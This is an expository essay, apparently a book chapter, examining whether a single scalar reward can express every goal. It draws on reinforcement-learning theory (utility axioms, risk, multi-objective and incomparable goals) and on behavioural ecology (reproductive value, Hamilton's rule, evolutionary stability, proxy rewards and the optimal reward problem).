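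They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several worlds but no single reward that suits them all. If Alice cannot foresee which world Bob will enter, she may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

### Five axioms

Bowling and colleagues begin with preferences between outcomes instead of policies. An outcome is a history, a finite sequence of observations and actions, and a goal is a ranking of histories and of gambles between them. A reward expresses the goal if one history or gamble has a higher expected return than another exactly when it ranks higher. Such a reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to found expected utility theory.

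1. Completeness. Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. A judge violates this if she cannot say that a just outcome is better than a merciful one, or worse, or exactly as good.
2. Transitivity. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate and chocolate to an apple violates this, and no three numbers could represent such a circle.
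3. Independence. If A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided the alternative is the same in both cases. Suppose someone prefers a certain £3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of £4,000, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of £4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of £3,000. The second choice is the first with a three-in-four chance of getting nothing mixed into both options, so the preference should not have changed.
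4. Continuity. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A taxi firm violates this if it prefers quick trips to slow ones but would not accept any risk of a fatal crash, however small, to save time.
5. Temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event. The guest who wants matching drinks violates this. After tea in the morning he prefers tea in the evening, and after coffee he prefers coffee. A factor of this kind can shrink his preference between evening drinks, but it cannot reverse it.

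In symbols, if $t \cdot A$ means the event $t$ followed by the history $A$, the fifth axiom requires

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)]$$

The first four axioms guarantee that a utility function $u$ exists, and the fifth lets us write it as a discounted sum of rewards. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, and let the reward $r(t)$ be the utility of $t$ on its own. If $B$ is the empty history, the equation becomes $u(t\cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$. This is the reward now plus the discounted value of everything afterwards, which is how a return is defined. The discount factor $\gamma(t)$ can vary from one event to another, and a designer who uses a constant factor can express fewer goals.

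Under the theorem, the truth of the reward hypothesis depends on whether all goals satisfy the five axioms. Psychologists, most famously Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have found that people often choose in ways that violate the first four. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. That is a good answer when the behaviour is a mistake, but it works less well when people understand that their preferences violate an axiom and still stand by them, as some do with independence. The taxi firm's policy is easier to dismiss, since any firm that runs taxis accepts some risk of a fatal crash.

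Rejecting independence can also mean violating a weaker principle that Bowling and colleagues describe, sequential consistency, by which the best thing to do now should not depend on things that could have happened but did not. Goals with a constraint on an average can violate it. Suppose a courier saves fuel by driving slowly, but may be late on at most half of its days on average. If fallen trees block the road and make it late half the time, the courier must be punctual whenever the road is clear. If trees block the road only one day in ten, the courier may be late on four out of nine clear days. So what it should do on a clear road depends on how likely the road was to be blocked. This is hard to defend on a single day, but it seems less strange over a long career, in which the blocked days do occur.

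### Risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate ask which familiar kinds of goal a single reward cannot express. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including mediocre ones, because an agent in a complicated world will probably never find the best policy.

Caution is one such goal. Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed return of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, so an agent that maximises expected return takes it. Economists represent a more cautious attitude with a function that flattens out as the total grows, such as a square root. The guaranteed return then scores $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and the gamble scores $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{11} \approx 1.66$, so the cautious agent takes the guaranteed return.

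If the agent receives only one amount, the designer can make the reward its square root. This doesn't work when the agent receives several amounts over time, because caution applies to the total. Another 5 is worth $\sqrt{9}-\sqrt{4} = 1$ to an agent that already has 4, but 2.24 to an agent with nothing. A Markov reward must be the same in both cases unless the state records the running total. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if a Markov reward ranks all possible sequences of events in the same order as the original reward, its returns must be a rescaled and shifted copy of the original returns, so the attitude to risk stays the same. Silver and colleagues wrote that a scalar reward could represent risk-averse goals, which is true only if the state contains enough memory or the environment has a special structure.

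"Survival" can mean different goals. Suppose one option guarantees an agent 100 steps of life, while another gives it an even chance of 300 steps or immediate death. With an undiscounted reward of 1 for each step alive, the gamble has the higher expected total, 150 compared with 100. But if the goal is to be alive at step 100, the first option always succeeds and the gamble succeeds only half the time. To express that goal, the designer needs to include a clock in the state and reward the agent once, at step 100. Reproduction raises similar problems, because a lineage's long-run growth under risk depends on more than its average number of offspring.

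Skalse and Abate also introduce modal tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. Suppose two robots walk down identical-looking slopes into two caves. One slope is dry and the other is too slippery to climb. The robots pass through the same states and take the same actions, so they receive the same ordinary reward, but only the robot on the dry slope has obeyed the instruction.

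For any one cave, a designer could list the places from which return is impossible and penalise the robot for entering them, but no single reward does this for every cave. Skalse and Abate consider such lists unsatisfactory because reinforcement learning is meant to let an agent enter a world nobody has mapped. They add that a method requiring a model of the world is arguably not reinforcement learning. That seems too strict, since many reinforcement-learning agents learn a model as they go and could use it to work out which slopes they can climb.

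An agent may still be able to learn a goal that no Markov reward, the standard kind, can express. Researchers have built special algorithms for cautious agents, for agents with several objectives and for some modal tasks. The limits on what Markov rewards can express therefore leave open what agents can learn.

### One number or several

Many goals involve several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that when a ranking of policies depends on several separate rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce it only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of those rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes giving one objective absolute priority and using the others to break ties, judging each policy by its worst score, or maximising one objective while keeping another above a minimum.

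The example of a care robot with two patients on different floors shows what a weighted sum can miss. The robot can spend the day with one patient or go back and forth, which wastes time on the stairs. The table gives the units of help each patient receives, followed by three ways of scoring the day.

| Robot's day | Patient A | Patient B | Equal weights | Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | Worse-off patient |
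|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Stay with B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Go back and forth | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If A's weight is $w$ and B's is $1-w$, staying with A scores $10w$, staying with B scores $10(1-w)$ and going back and forth scores 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects going back and forth, even though it is the only option that helps both patients.

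The robot could instead toss a coin each morning to decide where to stay. Each patient would then receive 5 units on average, more than the 4 each receives when the robot goes back and forth. If only averages matter, the weighted sum is right to reject going back and forth. But on any given day one patient would get no help, and if that is dangerous, the average leaves out what matters most. Even on averages alone, the weighted sum does not favour fairness. With equal weights, tossing a coin scores 5, the same as always neglecting B, and with any other weights the robot scores highest by always staying with the same patient.

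A single number that is not a weighted sum can rank the balanced option highest. At the end of each day, the designer could reward the robot with the amount of help received by whichever patient got less. The robot would get 4 for going back and forth and 0 for staying on one floor. As with the matching drinks, the state must include some memory, here of how much help each patient has had since the morning.

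Peter Vamplew and eleven colleagues argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that intelligent agents should instead receive a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective. They emphasise flexibility as well as the compromises that weighted sums miss. An agent that receives a separate score for each patient can learn how to help B even while A has priority, and can change its behaviour almost at once if B becomes seriously ill. An agent that receives only the total cannot tell from it whom it has helped. Vamplew and colleagues add that an agent with separate scores can explain its decisions better, by reporting which objective it sacrificed and what a different trade-off would have produced.

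General intelligence requires flexibility, but the extra information can come from observation instead of reward. If the robot can see how each patient is doing, it can learn to predict how its actions affect both of them while still receiving one number to maximise. A vector reward makes this easier and perhaps more reliable.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward could produce some abilities, including imitation and a basic language. They doubt that it could account for the full complexity of human language, in which a speaker may want to persuade someone while keeping that person's trust. This example is less convincing because an agent with one long-term reward also has a reason to protect trust. It will do better later if others still believe it.

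The usual reply to the case for vector rewards is that an agent can only do one thing at a time, so it must eventually rank its options. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent with a vector reward still needs a way to use it to make decisions. And if an agent ranks a finite number of options consistently, one can always represent that ranking by giving better options higher numbers.

That reply is not enough to support the reward hypothesis, because it gives one number to each complete policy, while the hypothesis requires numbers for individual steps that add up to the right total. For example, the care robot could rank its policies by the average help that the worse-off patient receives. Every policy would then have a number, but by Skalse and Abate's theorem no Markov reward on the original states would reproduce the ranking. With strict priorities, even giving each policy one number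 can be impossible. If safety varies continuously and always comes before comfort, each level of safety needs a separate interval of numbers to rank the levels of comfort within it, and there are too many levels of safety for all the intervals to fit on the number line.

Both sides are therefore partly right, because a decision needs a ranking of the options, but that ranking need not come from a sum of rewards. An animal choosing between food and water faces a similar problem, since it must somehow combine its bodily needs before it can act.

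### Goals that resist comparison

All of this assumes that the objectives can be compared. Abel and colleagues question that assumption, and with it the completeness axiom, in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. Abel and colleagues give the everyday example of a walk on the beach and a breakfast. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. A designer who puts two values into one reward must choose the respect in which to compare them and then set an exchange rate between them.

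Incomparable options cannot be treated as a tie and given the same number. Suppose someone cannot decide between a career in law and a career in music. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law should settle the matter, but often the person remains as undecided as before. No assignment of numbers can represent this, because if law and music have the same number and better-paid law has a higher one, then better-paid law must also beat music.

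Once the person chooses a career, a number can describe the choice, but it would add a ranking that the person did not have when deciding. This may be harmless when predicting behaviour. It matters more when a designer wants to give an agent somebody else's goals, because the agent would then weigh those goals against each other in a way that this person never accepted.

Abel and colleagues say that the reward hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma, since Sutton meant it to organise thinking about goals, and it has led to many of the field's best results. They ask designers to learn what the five axioms commit them to and to stay open to other ways of describing a goal, such as statements in logic, but they don't conclude that designers should give up rewards. Another possibility is to keep several numbers and count one option as better only when it scores higher on all of them.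 This allows for values that can't be compared, but it leaves many pairs of options unranked, so the agent would need another rule for choosing between them.

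## Fitness as a common currency for animal behaviour

An animal has to weigh food against safety, and its present young against the chance of another mate, though these have no obvious common unit. Behavioural ecology, the study of how natural selection shapes behaviour, compares them by their expected effect on fitness. *Modelling and interpreting fish bioenergetics* gives a slightly simplified version, in which fitness is the resources an animal can put into reproduction multiplied by its chance of surviving to use them. Suppose a fish that feeds cautiously has energy for 100 eggs and a 90 per cent chance of living to lay them, while a fish that feeds boldly has energy for 150 eggs and a 50 per cent chance. The cautious fish can expect to lay 90 eggs and the bold one 75, so caution is better here.

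This treats an animal's life as one choice, but animals choose repeatedly, and a meal matters more on some days than on others. In 1986 the biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston proposed a "common currency" that allows for both.

### Reproductive value

Their currency is reproductive value, the number of surviving offspring that an animal in a given state can expect from a given time onwards. The state can include anything that matters biologically, such as energy reserves, body temperature or the size of a territory. As McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, set it out, the reproductive value of an animal in state $x$ at time $t$ is

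$$V(x,t) = \max_u \big\{ B(x,t;u) + E_u[V(X_{t+1},\,t+1)] \big\}$$

Here $u$ is an action, $B$ is the expected number of offspring the animal produces during this step that survive to the end of it, and $X_{t+1}$ is the animal's next state. A dead animal has a reproductive value of zero.

The equation has the same form as the value of a state in reinforcement learning, with surviving offspring as the reward and no discounting. Eating a seed gives no reward in itself and matters only because it moves the animal into a state from which it can expect more offspring.

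Since the value at each step depends on the value at the next, the calculation starts at the end of the season and works backwards. For example, a small bird on a winter afternoon needs at least 3 units of energy at dusk to survive the night. If it survives, it can expect 2 offspring in the future. Each hour it can hide and lose 1 unit, or feed in the open. If it feeds, it has a 10 per cent chance of being caught by a hawk, a 60 per cent chance of finding food and gaining a net 1 unit, and a 30 per cent chance of finding nothing and losing 1 unit. The table shows the expected number of offspring from each choice, assuming the bird makes the best choices afterwards.

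| Energy now | Hide, one hour left | Feed, one hour left | Hide, two hours left | Feed, two hours left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.8 |

With one hour left, a bird with 3 units should feed, because it will certainly die overnight if it hides. A bird with 4 units already has enough, so it should hide. With two hours left, however, the bird with 4 units should also feed. The value of feeding is then 1.56, which is the 60 per cent chance of reaching 5 units multiplied by the value of having 5 units an hour later (2), plus the 30 per cent chance of falling to 3 units multiplied by the value of having 3 units an hour later (1.2).

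The same values give the largest risk of death that an animal should accept for a given amount of food. *An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain during dieting* uses this risk to measure the urge to put on fat. The risk equals $1 - V/V'$, where $V$ is the animal's value without the food and $V'$ is its value with it. With two hours left, a bird with 2 units should accept a risk of up to 54 per cent for 2 more units, since they would raise its value from 0.72 to 1.56. A bird with 3 units should accept up to 22 per cent, and a bird with 5 units should accept no risk.

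The currency therefore supplies an exchange rate between food and safety, but the rate changes with the animal's state and the time of day. The threshold at dusk is also a lethal limit, and a single number can easily represent it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026), however, argues that bodily needs have lethal limits and so work as constraints to satisfy, which a single reward cannot represent in general. That is true of a rule such as "gather food while keeping the risk of death below a fixed budget". But an animal that trades risk for offspring has no fixed budget, and the hungry bird is right to accept a risk that would exceed most fixed budgets.

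Mating and parental care can also be compared by their effects on fitness. Suppose a male bird and his mate will raise 4 young if he stays, but she will raise only 2 if he deserts. By deserting, he may find a second mate and father 3 more surviving young. If his chance of finding one is 50 per cent, deserting gives him $2 + 1.5 = 3.5$ offspring on average, so he should stay. At 80 per cent the average rises to 4.4, so he should leave.

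Biologists can get less obvious predictions from the method. Real birds stay below their maximum weight in winter, even though fat protects them against a night without food. McNamara and colleagues report a model in which the danger of feeding does not depend on how fat the bird is. In the long run, some of the birds that follow the model's best strategy are at the maximum weight. The difference between the model and real birds suggests that being fat is itself dangerous, most likely because a heavy bird is slower to escape and has to feed for longer.

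In these models, starvation usually kills far fewer birds than predators do, even though the risk of starving strongly affects the birds' behaviour. Improving a safe but poor food source can increase starvation, because animals then spend more time there and less at a richer, more dangerous source. Predators catch fewer of them, but they eat less on average. An animal can therefore maximise its total expected offspring without doing well at everything that contributes to that total.

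More recently, *A general framework for modelling trade‐offs in adaptive behaviour* (Houston, Fromhage and McNamara) used reproductive value to bring together trade-offs that biologists had mostly studied in pairs. The biologist still has to supply all the probabilities and do the calculation. A vole under a hawk feels fear and does not count future offspring, so its fear at best approximates the result of that calculation.

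### Thin fish in moonlight

*Life stage shapes condition-dependent foraging under predation risk in an electric fish* (Poon and Crampton, 2026) tested whether animals in poor condition take more risk, using the sand knifefish. This fish lives in Amazonian streams, finds its food at night by sensing electric fields, and buries itself in the sand when moonlight would expose it to predators that hunt by sight. It lives up to two years and breeds only in the second.

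Researchers first caught 292 wild fish in Peru and examined their stomachs. On dark nights, a fish's condition (its weight for its length) did not predict how much it had eaten. More than half of the 59 fish caught on bright nights had empty stomachs, and the thinner fish in this group had eaten more.

In the laboratory, they kept 23 adult and 21 juvenile fish in separate tanks under artificial moonlight. About half of each group received as much food as they could eat, and the rest received a fifth of that. The fish emit electric pulses faster when they are out of the sand, so the experimenters could record when each one was exposed. At the last full moon, their fitted model predicted 57 minutes of activity that night for an adult a third below normal weight, 26 minutes for a less underweight one, and little or none for an adult above normal weight. On moonless nights, body condition made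 no detectable difference. When the experimenters slowly raised the light, thin adults stayed out until it was roughly ten times as bright as when well-fed adults hid.

Condition had no detectable effect on how long juveniles were active. Poon and Crampton had predicted this difference between juveniles and adults, because an adult has little time to regain weight before its only breeding season, while a juvenile has much longer and probably faces a low risk of death. In many other species the effect of condition is stronger in juveniles, and the theory allows either pattern, depending on the species' life history. The result therefore supports their reasoning about this fish more than it supports a general law.

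The experiment has other limitations. Nobody counted the fish that predators killed in moonlight. The adults needed about five months of short rations to become thin enough and the juveniles only about two, so the two groups differed in more than age. Adult risk-taking changed in the predicted direction, but that doesn't show that the fish weighed the danger correctly, because fish that simply became bolder as they got hungrier could produce much the same results.

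### Birds that gamble

A more specific prediction is about when an animal should gamble on food. Suppose a bird has one feeding visit left before dusk and can choose between a certain 4 seeds and an even chance of 1 or 7. Both options give 4 on average. If the bird needs 3 more seeds to survive the night, it should take the certain 4. If it needs 5, it should gamble, because 4 seeds are too few and the gamble gives it an even chance of surviving. More generally, under the energy budget rule, an animal should avoid variable food when it expects to end the day with enough energy and prefer it when it expects to fall short.

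*Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) describes an experiment that offered these amounts to yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds. The birds preferred the variable feeder at 1°C, when they needed more energy to keep warm, and the constant one at 19°C.

Kacelnik and El Mouden (2013), in *Triumphs and trials of the risk paradigm*, credit the first junco study, published in 1980, with transforming research on foraging. But by 2013 most experiments had failed to find the predicted switch, and the share of failures was rising. McNamara and colleagues also accept that the data do not support the predictions of gambling. They suggest that an animal in a laboratory may not treat the experiment as the experimenter does. It cannot know that the options will stay the same or that no predator will appear, and it may not know the odds, which it has to learn from the seeds it gets.

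That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any odd choice in a laboratory could be a sensible response to some natural environment. *On the origin of risk sensitivity* instead proposes a "gradual" budget rule, of which the original is a special case. Both replies still explain behaviour in terms of reproductive value. When a prediction fails, biologists usually revise their assumptions about what the animal knows or needs, so experiments like these test particular models much better than they test the idea that animals behave as though maximising fitness.

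### When expected offspring is the wrong count

So far the currency has been the expected number of surviving offspring. This can be the wrong measure even for an animal with no relatives to consider.

One reason is timing. Suppose animals of one type each leave 2 surviving offspring at the age of one year and then die, while animals of another type leave 3 at the age of two and then die. In two years the first type multiplies by 4 and the second by only 3, so the type with fewer offspring per lifetime takes over. Biologists correct for this by discounting later offspring. If a population multiplies by $\lambda$ each year under the best strategy, $l_k$ is the chance of surviving to age $k$, and $b_k$ is the reproduction expected at that age, the quantity to maximise is

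$$\sum_k \lambda^{-k}\, l_k\, b_k$$

The discount factor here is $1/\lambda$. It comes from the population's growth, so nobody has to choose it. When the population is stable, there is no discounting for time.

Offspring also differ in quality. High-ranking female hyenas have more offspring than low-ranking ones, and their daughters tend to inherit their rank. McNamara and colleagues point out that even the number of grandchildren can then be a poor measure of success, so they define fitness as the rate at which a type multiplies in the long run.

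Fluctuating conditions cause a deeper problem. Suppose type A multiplies by 2.0 in good years and 0.4 in bad ones, while type B multiplies by 1.1 and 1.0. Good and bad years are equally common. A's average multiplier is 1.2 and B's is 1.05, so A appears fitter. But over ten good years and ten bad ones, in any order, the populations change by

$$A:\ 2.0^{10} \times 0.4^{10} = 0.8^{10} \approx 0.11 \qquad B:\ 1.1^{10} \times 1.0^{10} \approx 2.6$$

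Starting from 1,000 of each, there would be about 107 of type A and 2,594 of type B.

If the weather is random, the expected size of A after 20 years is $1.2^{20}$, or about 38, times its starting size. This average is correct, but it depends on rare runs of good years in which A becomes enormous. A shrinks in about three out of four 20-year periods, and as time goes on it becomes almost certain to dwindle away.

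Taking logarithms turns multiplication over the years into addition. The average logarithm of A's yearly growth is $\tfrac12(\ln 2.0 + \ln 0.4) \approx -0.11$, and B's is about $+0.05$. The type with the higher average, B, is fitter. A scalar objective therefore still works, because if each year's reward is the logarithm of that year's growth, the rewards add up to the logarithm of the total growth. An agent that is cautious about a total usually has to remember the running total, but here it does not, because a given percentage change counts the same however large the population is.

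The objective now applies to the whole type, however, and pursuing it may leave a single member worse off. One example, similar to Cohen's 1966 model of seed germination, is a desert plant whose seeds each leave 4 seeds if they germinate in a good year and none if they germinate in a bad one. A seed that stays dormant survives either way. The type dies out in the first bad year if every seed germinates, and it never grows if none does. If good and bad years are equally common, the type grows fastest in the long run when one third of its seeds germinate each year. It then multiplies by 2 in a good year and by $\tfrac23$ in a bad one, so it grows by a third over each such pair of years.

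A seed that germinates leaves 2 descendants the next year on average, and a dormant one leaves only 1. By this count, the two-thirds of seeds that stay dormant in the best mixture do worse than they could. The best mixture differs from what is best for each seed because all the seeds share the same weather. If each seed's luck were independent, about half would succeed every year, and a type that always germinated would reliably double.

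### Hamilton's rule

The dormant seeds suggest that selection can favour a trait that leaves its bearer with fewer offspring. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when this happens among relatives. A gene can spread through the offspring of the animal that carries it, or through that animal's effect on the reproduction of others that carry the same gene.

Suppose a rare gene makes an animal give up 1 offspring of its own to help a full sister raise 3 extra offspring. In species with two parents, each offspring has a one-in-two chance of inheriting a given copy of a gene from its parent, so giving up 1 offspring removes an average of 0.5 copies from the next generation. The sister has a one-in-two chance of carrying the same gene from a shared parent, and each of her extra offspring has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it from her if she does. The help therefore adds an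 average of $3 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.75$ copies. Because this is more than the 0.5 copies lost, the gene becomes more common.

Hamilton's rule puts this generally. A gene for helping spreads if

$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $b$ is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and $r$ is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative carries the same copy by descent. For full siblings $r$ is ½, so 3 extra offspring count as 1.5 and outweigh the 1 that the helper loses. For first cousins $r$ is ⅛, so the same help counts as 0.375 and the gene declines.

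An animal that follows Hamilton's rule may leave fewer offspring than one that ignores it. In some social insects, most workers leave none and spend their lives raising their mother's young. So if anything is being maximised, it is the number of gene copies rather than the individual's own offspring, which is why the rule defines the objective for the gene instead of the individual.

Inclusive fitness converts that count back into a number for the individual. It starts with an animal's own offspring, leaves out those it has only because others helped, and adds the extra offspring it enables its relatives to have, weighted by relatedness. The sister's helper gains $-1 + 1.5 = +0.5$ by helping. The individual again has a single number, but it depends on who the individual's relatives are and what happens to their offspring, possibly when the helper is far away or dead.

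### What the others do

Whether a male bird should desert depends on his chance of finding a second mate. That chance falls as more males desert, because more of them compete for the females still available. Deserting gives $2 + 3p$ offspring, where $p$ is the chance of finding a second mate, and staying gives 4, so the two are equal when $p = \tfrac23$. When $p$ is higher, deserters do better and become more common, which lowers $p$ again. The population can settle at a mix of staying and deserting males in which no male would gain by switching.

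Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once almost all of a population follows it, selection keeps out any rare alternative. The alternative must do worse than the common strategy, or do equally well at first and then worse as it spreads. This definition compares strategies within a population rather than one whole population with another.

Trees show how different the two comparisons can be. Suppose every tree in a wood of short trees leaves 10 seedlings. A lone tall tree shades its neighbours and leaves 12, so tall trees spread. Once all the trees are tall, none gets extra light and each still uses energy to grow its trunk, so each leaves only 7. A short tree among them would leave only 4, so short trees cannot spread again. Selection has favoured the fitter variant throughout, but the average tree now leaves 7 seedlings instead of 10.

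When a population's size is constant, each resident type multiplies by exactly 1 per year, however well adapted its members are. McNamara and colleagues still describe this as maximal fitness, because every possible mutant would multiply by less than 1 if the residents are stable. A new predator or a more efficient rival can change which mutants would succeed without changing the resident type. So fitness, unlike a designer's fixed reward for collecting pebbles, favours different traits as other organisms evolve.

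### Whether organisms maximise anything

Biologists disagree about how far one can treat an organism as an agent that maximises fitness. Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, has defended the idea for many years. In his "formal Darwinism" project, he looks for mathematical links between changes in gene frequencies and the choices of an ideal maximising agent. Roughly, if every organism in his models makes the best available choice, selection is not expected to change gene frequencies and no alternative strategy could spread. He also argues the converse. When organisms affect one another, he treats inclusive fitness as the quantity they appear designed to maximise.

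His critics object that links of this kind describe populations with no fitter variant left for selection to favour. The links do not show that a population will reach that state, and genetics can prevent it. The standard example is the gene behind sickle-cell disease. Where malaria is common, people with one sickle copy and one ordinary copy do best, because they resist malaria without having the disease. But on average, only half the children of two such people inherit the same combination. Suppose people with two ordinary copies have 0.8 times the fitness of those with one of each, and people with two sickle copies have a fitness of zero. Selection then keeps the sickle version at one copy in six, and only about 28 per cent of people are born with the fittest combination.

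In that case average fitness still rises as far as the mixing of genes allows. When several genes interact, however, selection can lower average fitness, as in a 1964 result by Moran that McNamara and colleagues cite. Defenders of maximisation reply that the genetic system itself evolves. For instance, a rare duplication could put both versions of the sickle gene on one chromosome, so that parents would pass on the advantage intact. Given enough time for such mutations, the stable endpoints may be optimal. This is a reasonable argument about endpoints, but a population may take a very long time to reach one, and its environment may change first.

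Inclusive fitness is disputed because calculating it requires dividing up credit for offspring. This is easy when each act of help adds a fixed number of offspring. It is harder when two helpers can drive off a predator together but neither can do so alone, since each could be credited with all the saved offspring or none. Hamilton's rule can still hold if $b$ and $c$ are averages over the population, but these averages may change as helping becomes more common, in which case an animal would no longer have a fixed quantity to maximise.

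Hamidi and Deacon reject maximisation more broadly. They point out that gene frequencies can drift randomly, that organisms escape competition by finding new niches, and that many variants persist because they are good enough to survive. They also argue that nobody can rank organisms from different niches in a single order, since there is no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers are better, and conclude that no scalar reward can represent the goal of evolution. This is a good reason to doubt that the whole history of life is moving towards one objective, but a weaker reason to doubt that a grasshopper's own options can be ranked, since ranking them doesn't require comparing grasshoppers with grass.

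Much of behavioural ecology doesn't depend on whether evolution as a whole maximises anything. Biologists can predict whether voles will leave cover by using reproductive value to work out which of the available strategies selection would favour under present conditions. Citing evolution as the precedent for a single reward requires a stronger claim, that one fixed number guided the process that produced intelligence. But fitness has a value only relative to a particular population and environment, and both kept changing while intelligence evolved.

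## Why evolution gives animals proxy rewards

Animals learn from proxy rewards, which stand in for fitness without being the same thing. Even when a biologist can put a number on an animal's fitness, the animal never receives that number. A vole looks for seeds, warmth and other voles, and shows no sign of wanting descendants. This is puzzling, because natural selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, so one might expect an animal that wanted exactly that to do best. One proxy reward is the taste of sugar, which usually indicates energy, but people also enjoy sweeteners that contain almost none. Contraception similarly separates sex from reproduction.

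### Why fitness makes a poor reward

Offspring arrive too late and too rarely for an animal to learn much from them. Suppose an animal makes one decision a minute for 12 hours a day and breeds once a year. It makes about 263,000 decisions between litters. With a discount factor very close to 1, the next litter would not be negligible in the animal's return, but the animal still could not tell from it which of those decisions had helped.

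Luck makes the problem worse. Suppose a new way of feeding raises the average number of surviving young from 2.0 to 2.2 a year, and the actual number varies randomly around the average, following a Poisson distribution. The animal would have to try each way of feeding for about 420 years before the difference reached two standard errors, a common rough threshold for distinguishing a real effect from chance. Natural selection can act on the same difference because its effects accumulate across many animals and generations. The animal can learn far more from hunger, because it can feel within hours whether it has fed well.

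An animal also has no way to sense its fitness. Its nervous system has to compute any reward from things it can detect, and descendants are hard to detect. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has hatched in its nest, and in many species a male never meets his young. Inclusive fitness would be even harder to sense. Even a perfect count of descendants would be only a noisy sample of fitness, because fitness is an expected number of descendants. Sugar is much easier to detect, since an animal needs only a receptor on its tongue.

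Finally, some mistakes kill an animal before it can learn from them. Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), takes an example from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. Many people stay afraid of a snake even after someone tells them it is harmless. The fear can still be rational, because people sometimes misidentify snakes and could die testing their own judgement.

Suppose one snake in a hundred kills any animal that picks it up, and the animal could otherwise expect 2 more offspring. Picking up a snake then reduces the animal's expected offspring by 0.02, so a fear of all snakes is worth having if avoiding one reduces them by less than that. An animal could not easily learn this for itself, because a living animal has survived every snake it has picked up and so has reason to think snakes are safe.

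### The optimal reward problem

None of this determines which proxies an animal should have. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated that as a problem of optimisation, in which evolution searches for the reward that makes a learning animal fittest. In the notation of a longer paper from 2010, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, the best reward for an agent $A$ is

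$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E\sim P(\mathcal{E})}\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\{F(h)\}$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $A$ is the agent, including its senses, its memory and its way of learning, but not its reward.
- $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of rewards the agent could have. Each candidate $r_A$ turns features of what the agent has observed and done into a number.
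- $P(\mathcal{E})$ gives the probability that the agent will live in each possible environment $E$.
- $h$ is the history of one whole life, which an agent produces by learning from $r_A$ in the environment $E$.
- $F(h)$ is the fitness of that life, such as the number of offspring.
- The two $\mathbb{E}$ symbols take averages, over environments and over the chance events within a life, and $\arg\max$ picks out the reward with the highest average.

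Each test of a candidate reward starts with an untrained agent in an environment. The agent learns from that reward for its whole life, and then its fitness is measured, regardless of how much reward it collected. Each candidate's score is the average fitness over many environments.

Which proxy reward is best depends on which environments are common. Suppose the only candidates are a reward for eating red things and a reward for eating sweet things. In a wood where all the red berries are safe, the reward for redness leads to 10 offspring and the reward for sweetness to 8, because an agent rewarded for sweetness takes longer to learn which berries to pick. In a wood where some red berries are poisonous, the reward for redness leads to 1 offspring and the reward for sweetness to 6. If the two woods are equally common, sweetness is the better reward, with an average of 7 offspring compared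 with 5.5. If nine woods in ten are safe, redness is better, with an average of 9.1 compared with 7.8.

One candidate reward is fitness itself. If fitness is the number of children, for example, this reward is 1 at the birth of each child and 0 at all other times. Singh and colleagues require the set of candidates to include it, so by definition the best reward does at least as well as fitness. Only experiments can show how much better another reward can do, and what that reward looks like.

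### Thirst and closed boxes

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, and walls with gaps in them divide the grid into four rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water, and these corners change only between lives. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step. Drinking relieves its thirst, which then has a 10 per cent chance of returning at each step. A thirsty agent cannot eat. The agent's fitness rises by 1 for every step on which it is not hungry, and drinking does not itself add to fitness.

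The agent learned over a life of 75,000 steps using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return from each action in each state. The experimenters tried 3,240 rewards, each of which gave a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best reward was as follows.

| State of the agent | Best reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
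| Not hungry, but thirsty | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 0.5 |

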